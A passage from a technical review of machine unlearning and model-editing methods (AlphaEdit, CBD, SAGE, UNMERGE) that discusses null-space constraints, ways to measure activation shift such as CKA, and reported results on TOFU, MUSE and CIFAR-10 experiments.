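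The choice of rank is therefore a trade-off. Protecting more directions spares more retained inputs, but it leaves a smaller part of the forget input outside the protected directions, so the edit has to be larger.

*CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a constraint based only on retained data becomes unreliable when the forget and retained data are very similar, as when all the questions follow the same template. Its method uses gradients on both sets to estimate how strongly a change along each direction in weight space would affect each set. It then picks directions with a strong effect on the forget data and a limited effect on the retained data. A null-space constraint would reject a direction that retained inputs use a little, even if it separated the two sets well.

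CBD trains a small auxiliary model instead of editing the model that should forget. The auxiliary model behaves differently from a reference model on forget questions, and CBD uses this difference to route those questions elsewhere. Its method for choosing directions could still work for direct edits, but these would lose the guarantee of no change on retained inputs.

### Many layers and many edits

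Each projector is computed from the unedited network, but edits to earlier layers may change a later layer's input. This wouldn't matter if the constraints held exactly. On a protected input, the first edited layer would give its old output at every position, so the next edited layer would receive its old input and its own constraint would still apply, and so on through the last edited layer. Repeated edits to one layer would also leave its output on protected inputs unchanged, because each edit would add zero to that output.

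When constraints are only approximate, the small changes they leave at one layer can grow at later ones. If a change of 0.01 reaches a later edited layer in an unprotected direction that ΔW multiplies by 40, it adds 0.4 there. GROM limits this growth by collecting new activations after each layer's edit. Ju and colleagues keep their projectors fixed throughout training, but their retain loss depends on the whole network's output, so it can correct errors that build up across layers. Nullify, which has no such correction, used 14 layers on Qwen3-8B and 10 on Llama-2. The extra layers may have contributed to the poorer retention on Qwen3-8B, though the models differ in many other ways.

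Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how long the protection lasts over repeated edits. At 2,000 edits, their efficacy and specificity figures were within about a point of the original ones. They then continued to 10,000:

| Model | Efficacy at 2,000 edits | At 5,000 | At 10,000 | Specificity at 2,000 edits | At 5,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
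| Llama-3-8B | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% | 68.96% | 49.49% | 52.86% |
| GPT-J | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% | 75.70% | 51.41% | 62.18% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% | 66.05% | 51.31% | 51.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% | 66.46% | 46.72% | 44.86% |

Both measures compare two candidate answers, so guessing would score 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real, and there is good reason to doubt it. If 97.83% of edits were successful after all 10,000, at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have been working then, but only about 2,400 were working at 5,000 edits. Later edits teach other facts and shouldn't repair the earlier ones. The GPT-J figure at 5,000 edits may therefore come from a faulty run. All four models scored almost the same at that point, so the other three figures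 need checking too.

Suresh and Hariharan's tests of general ability, run every thousand edits, are easier to trust. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, with most of the decline after 5,000. Its score on a reading test fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J's scores declined gradually and partly recovered. These results are consistent with the constraint holding only approximately, but the penalty on earlier edits may also contribute, because each new fact has to fit in among thousands of others as K<sub>p</sub> grows. Suresh and Hariharan didn't separate the two causes.

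AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. Phi-3 performed at about chance on the test even before editing, so its result is weak evidence. On Gemma-2, efficacy reached only 45%, and specificity fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the normalisation that Gemma-2 applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. This could explain why the edits missed their targets. It can't by itself explain the damage to other facts, because if ΔWx is zero, the MLP's output is the same as before the edit, and so is the normalised output.

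Fang and colleagues also reported that edited models wrote fluent text, but in Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction the text was incoherent. A fault in the released text-generation code was partly responsible, and it affected the unedited models too. After Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models wrote normally but the edited ones still did not. They could not determine whether this was due to the edits or to a remaining fault in the code.

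## Can the shift be measured and removed after unlearning?

Anyone with both the original and the unlearned model can measure the shift by running the same retained inputs through each and comparing the activations, whatever method produced the edit. Having both models also makes a repair possible, because the difference between their weights is the edit itself, which the editor can still change before releasing the model.

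### Three measurements and their blind spots

The most direct way to measure a global shift is to compute the change in the mean activation on retained data. In an affine layer whose inputs haven't changed, this equals ΔWν + Δb, where ν is the layer's mean input on that data. In a deeper layer, it also includes any shift caused by edits to earlier layers. This measurement doesn't detect changes that cancel out across inputs.

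The total response of the update, ‖ΔWX‖², is the sum of the squared lengths of the output changes over n retained inputs, which are the columns of X. It equals n‖ΔWν‖² plus the sum of ‖ΔW(x − ν)‖² over those inputs, where ν is their mean. A large total can therefore come from a common shift, from individual changes or from both. The total leaves out bias changes and the effect of altered inputs.

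Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar the inputs are to one another in the two models. With the activations as the columns of H and H′, it is

CKA = ⟨HᵀH, H′ᵀH′⟩ / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same, apart from scale. The standard version first subtracts each model's mean activation, so a global shift has no effect on it. Neither does a rotation, which makes CKA useful for comparing networks that were trained separately.

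Take four retained activations, (4, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 1), whose mean is (3, 2). Three edits to them give these results:

| Edit | Length of the mean change | Average squared change | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 0) to every activation | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reflect every activation through the mean | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Set the second number to 2 everywhere | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

CKA detects only the mildest of the three edits. The global shift and the reflection have the same average squared change and can be distinguished only by their mean change. The share of the change that is common to all inputs is 100% for the shift and 0% for the reflection.

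None of these measurements shows whether the model's answers change. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves this for the features of forgotten examples. If the final layer maps a vector to zero, adding that vector to the features does not change any score.

### A drift that outlasts the forgetting

Zhang and colleagues use "retain activation bias" to mean the drift that an unlearning update causes in retained activations. "Bias" here means deviation, and the models in their experiments have no bias terms. They give no formula for this drift in the main text, but the correction they derive penalises the total response.

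Zhang and colleagues plot this drift over the course of an unlearning run. It rises sharply while retained ability drops, and both trends continue after forgetting has largely levelled off, so the later training steps do damage without causing much more forgetting. Stopping earlier would be the simplest remedy, but it requires access to the training run, and they want to repair models that someone else has already finished editing.

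### SAGE's correction

Their method, SAGE, treats each weight matrix separately. Let ΔW be the finished change to the matrix. SAGE replaces it with the matrix T that minimises

‖T − ΔW‖² + λ‖TX‖²

The first term keeps T close to the finished edit, which contains whatever the model needs in order to forget. The second penalises T's response on retained inputs. Without the first term, the best T would be zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

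T = ΔW(I + λXXᵀ)⁻¹

An SVD of X splits the input space into directions v, each with a singular value σ, for which XXᵀv = σ²v. The solution then acts on each direction separately:

Tv = ΔWv / (1 + λσ²)

If λσ² is 9, the edit's response along v shrinks to a tenth of its original size. σ is zero along directions in which the retained inputs have no component, so the edit is unchanged there. As λ grows, the correction approaches the hard projection of a null-space constraint.

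This weakens the edit, so SAGE then multiplies T by a factor α. It searches on a separate sample of forget examples for the α that restores the original edit's level of forgetting.

In the example with the forget input (3, 1) and the retained input (1, 3), gradient descent gave ΔW = (−1.2, −0.4), which changed the forget output by −4 and the retained output by −2.4. The retained direction has σ² = 10. With λ = 0.9, the change in the retained output shrinks to −0.24 and the change in the forget output to −2.70. Scaling the update by α = 1.48 restores the forget change to −4 and makes the retained change −0.36.

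Zhang and colleagues collect X from the activations at every token position in 128 retained examples. They keep the leading directions that account for 90% of the squared length and leave the edit unchanged along the rest. For a language model with three billion parameters, the correction takes about 9 minutes, compared with 22 to 38 minutes for the unlearning itself.

The shrinkage is probably close to a hard projection at these settings, because each σ² is a sum over all token positions. If 5,000 positions have an average squared coordinate of 0.01 along some direction, σ² is 50, and the default λ of 5 shrinks the edit's response to 1/251. The ablations are consistent with this. With a weighted form of gradient ascent (WGA) on the one-billion-parameter model, any λ from 0.01 to 10 gave a retained extraction strength between 0.722 and 0.736, compared with 0.629 at λ = 0.

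### Why the common mean shrinks most

SAGE does not subtract the mean ν from the activations, so the matrix XXᵀ contains the term nννᵀ, which adds n‖ν‖² to σ² along the direction of ν.

Suppose 1,000 retained inputs have a mean of length 3 and a variance of 1 in every direction. Then σ² is 10,000 along the mean and 1,000 along every other direction. With λ = 0.001, the edit's response shrinks to 1/11 of its original size along the mean and to 1/2 elsewhere. If SAGE centred the inputs first, σ² would be 1,000 everywhere, and the global shift at the retain mean would only halve. If the inputs also varied little along the mean, SAGE with centring would barely reduce the shift.

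UNMERGE, the method of Tang and colleagues, penalises the subtracted component's response along retained directions. For a forget direction that has a cosine of c with one retained direction and is orthogonal to the others, the exact solution shrinks the component by 1/(1 + γ + λc²), where γ is the weight of a size penalty. This factor depends on the overlap c but not on the size of the retained activations in that direction. Even if the retained basis included the mean, a large mean would therefore get no more protection than any other direction in the basis.

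The extra protection for the mean matters less in SAGE when λ is large, because all the protected directions then shrink almost to zero. A large mean can also leave other directions unprotected, as it can under NSRU's 90% rule. In the ablations, retained extraction strength for WGA was 0.677 when the protected directions held half the squared length, 0.734 at 90% and 0.748 at 95%. Protecting every direction gave 0.607, worse than the uncorrected 0.627, but worked best for RMU.

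A small sample is almost enough, since the WGA result was still 0.713 with 16 retained examples instead of 128. Sixteen examples are too few to cover many independent topics, but enough for a fair estimate of what all the questions in TOFU have in common. This suggests that a few widely shared directions, probably including the mean, account for much of the damage. Shrinking the edit along the mean alone would test this.

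### Biases and normalisation parameters

SAGE edits only the weight matrices of attention and the MLPs. Its published algorithm resets all other parameters to their values before unlearning, including the scale factors of the normalisation layers, the word embeddings and the final layer.

The reset removes any shift caused by changes to those parameters, but it also removes any forgetting those changes produced. If an edit worked through the final layer's bias, as BiasShift does, SAGE would undo it completely, and no value of α could restore it.

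The algorithm doesn't specify how to handle bias terms in the attention matrices, such as those in Qwen2.5. The experiments use Llama and Zephyr models, so they don't test how SAGE handles these biases. The editor could include them by appending the constant 1 to every input, as in the ridge calculation. SAGE would then shrink ΔW and Δb together, and the edit could keep a bias change that cancels ΔWν.

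### Results on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on TOFU with six unlearning methods, three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set, for a total of 54 comparisons. On average, retained extraction strength rose 26.3%, from 0.587 to 0.741, while extraction strength on the forget set fell slightly, from 0.127 to 0.123. Model utility rose from 0.609 to 0.623.

These are some of the individual results, before and after the correction. UNDIAL trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. Privacy leakage is an absolute value in per cent, and zero is ideal:

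| Model size | Share forgotten | Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forget set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5% | UNDIAL | 0.232 → 0.660 | 0.053 → 0.052 | 91.46 → 40.60 |
| 3B | 5% | Negative preference optimization | 0.140 → 0.543 | 0.060 → 0.057 | 20.52 → 30.72 |
| 8B | 10% | WGA | 0.537 → 0.809 | 0.033 → 0.033 | 57.99 → 56.59 |
| 1B | 1% | RMU | 0.216 → 0.691 | 0.032 → 0.031 | 46.28 → 84.53 |
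| 8B | 1% | RMU | 0.833 → 0.986 | 0.074 → 0.061 | 55.37 → 3.13 |
| 8B | 10% | RMU | 0.986 → 0.979 | 0.033 → 0.033 | 59.52 → 60.45 |

Retention improved in 51 of the 54 comparisons, and the three exceptions are RMU models that had lost little to begin with. Much of the damage to retained answers therefore lies along directions that can be found from a small retained sample.

The privacy results are less consistent. Average leakage fell from 68.3 to 64.1, but leakage got worse in 19 of the 54 comparisons. The RMU results on the 1% forget set go in opposite directions in the smallest and largest models. That set has only 40 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference. Leakage is also reported as an absolute value, which doesn't show whether the forget examples look too familiar or too unfamiliar to the model.

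On MUSE, the score for retained answers rose by 39.8% on average, but nearly two thirds of the gain came from two models that had collapsed on the Harry Potter books. On those books, GradDiff's score rose from 0.052 to 0.610, and the score of PDU, a constrained method, rose from 0.042 to 0.605. On the news articles, the average score rose only from about 0.43 to 0.46. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, MMLU accuracy rose by 5.2%, or about 2.5 percentage points. The RMU model gained 5.9 points on MMLU, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 26.1% to 27.9%.

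SAGE may work partly because it weakens edits that were stronger than necessary. Before rescaling, it reduced the squared response of the small WGA model's edit by 98.7% on retained inputs and 95.9% on forget inputs. Restoring the full response on forget inputs would require an α of about 5. Yet with α = 1, extraction strength on the forget set was only 0.037, so most of the original response was not needed for forgetting.

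It is therefore important to compare SAGE with a smaller version of the original edit. The run with λ = 0 leaves the edit's direction unchanged, and its retained score of 0.629 is far below SAGE's 0.734. This favours SAGE if Zhang and colleagues also tuned α for that run, but they don't specify this in their ablation.

Matching the original edit's forgetting may also be the wrong way to choose α. These are the results for WGA on the small model, with 10% forgotten:

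| Edit | Retained | Forget set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE with α = 0.8 | 0.781 | 0.046 | 5.23 |
| SAGE with α = 1 | 0.769 | 0.037 | 38.07 |
| SAGE with α matched to the original edit | 0.734 | 0.033 | 58.76 |
| SAGE with α = 6 | 0.389 | 0.033 | 54.52 |

A model that was never trained on any of the authors scores 0.055 on the forget set. The original edit lowered the score below that, so matching it reverses the excess forgetting. The weakest setting has the best retention and privacy, and its forget score is the closest to 0.055.

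### Is zero shift the right target?

SAGE counts every response on retained inputs as damage. But a model retrained without the forget set also has different activations from the original, so some change might be appropriate. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that if a model keeps learning after unlearning, comparing its outputs with those of its earlier version also penalises useful learning.

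*Erased, but Not Gone* has data on this question for an image classifier. The researchers used seven unlearning methods to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they retrained ten models without that class, using different random seeds, which took about one hour of GPU time. They held out an eleventh retrained model to check that their tests did not flag a model that had really been retrained.

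For each model, they analyzed the features just before the final layer, where the differences were clearest. They computed CKA with the retrained models, the mean change from the original model, and the cosine between that change and the mean change that retraining produces. Separately trained networks may order their features differently, which would make the cosine meaningless, but these CIFAR-10 models all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100.

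The last column compares the length of each method's mean change on retained images with the length of the change in one retrained model. POUR-P projects the features and leaves earlier layers alone:

| Model | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, retained | Cosine, forgotten class | Cosine, retained | Size of retained shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – | 0 |
| Eleventh retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 | – |
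| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 4.58 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 2.61 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 1.78 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 0.76 |

On retained images, the original model is about as similar to the retrained models (CKA 0.916) as they are to one another (0.914 to 0.936). By this measure, leaving activations on those images unchanged is as good as retraining.

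CKA can't detect a global shift, though, so we have to use the cosines to judge whether retraining shifts the mean. The changes from the original model to two retrained models have a cosine of 0.543 on retained images, but this doesn't show that removing the class shifts the mean, because both changes start from the same model. If every training run, including the original, landed at a random point around a common centre, both changes would include the same step from the original's position to that centre. In a space with many dimensions, their cosine would then be about 0.5 even if removing the class had no effect.

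More generally, if a share s of the squared length of the change is systematic, the cosine is about (1 + s)/2. The cosine of 0.956 for the forgotten class implies that about 91% of the change is systematic. The cosine of 0.543 for retained images implies about 9%, but the true share could be zero, since the retrained models' values range from 0.44 to 0.65. This calculation is not in the paper. It assumes that random variation affects the original model as much as the retrained ones, and there is only one original model to judge by.

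Zero shift is therefore a good target for retained images but a bad one for images of the forgotten class. Retraining shifts activations for the forgotten class in a consistent direction, but its effect on the mean activation for retained images is mostly chance, so there is no reason to reproduce it. A single offset applied to every image can't meet both targets.

The researchers count low cosines on retained images as a failure of the unlearning methods. The size of the shift is better evidence, because an edit that left these images' activations unchanged would have no shift direction to compare. Five of the seven methods moved the retained mean at least 1.7 times as far as retraining did. SCRUB's shift was 4.58 times as long as retraining's, but its retain accuracy was 98.98%, slightly above the original model's 98.35%. SCRUB also trains the final layer, which can adapt to the shifted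 features. A large global shift in one layer therefore doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy if later layers change with it.

These results come from removing classes from image classifiers. For a language model's pretraining data, nobody has ten retrained copies to compare with.

### Where the mismatch lies

*Erased, but Not Gone* also reports that the remaining mismatch on the forgotten class lies mainly along the direction in which retraining moves that class. The researchers split each feature vector into its part along that direction and the rest, then computed CKA for each part. For every method, CKA was lower along that direction than in the rest.

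The part along the direction is a single number per image, and a comparison of single numbers might give a low CKA in any direction. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with 100 random directions, and with the 45 directions that lead from one retrained model to another. The results differ between methods:

- For the original model and both versions of POUR, the mismatch along the retraining direction is clearly larger than in either control.
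- Boundary Shrink and SSD stand out against the directions between retrained models, but Boundary Shrink only moderately against random directions, and SSD hardly at all.
- SCRUB shows a moderate effect against the directions between retrained models and no convincing one against random directions.
- UNSIR and Amnesiac differ from retraining almost everywhere, with CKA below 0.1 in both parts.

The general claim is therefore too strong, though it holds well for some methods. It also has little bearing on a global shift, because CKA is computed after subtracting the means. With one number per image, CKA is then a squared correlation, which depends on how the images differ from one another along the direction. An edit could move the class's mean exactly as far as retraining does and still score badly.

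A linear probe shows more concretely what information about the forgotten class remains in a model's features. Probe accuracy on that class was 74.68% for Amnesiac and 45.14% for the retrained model in the same experiment, so Amnesiac's features kept information that retraining would not have left. That retrained model is a fairer comparison than the one from Gao and colleagues, beside which Amnesiac's accuracy looks unremarkable. SCRUB's accuracy of 46.02% is close to that of retraining, despite SCRUB's low CKA.

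The researchers also trained the edited and retrained models further on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until test accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained models reached it, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed 25 to 35 and kept far more accuracy on the other classes, so its leftover features made relearning easier. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. Amnesiac never reached 90% within the time allowed. Its features for the forgotten class resembled the retrained models' features less than SSD's or SCRUB's did.
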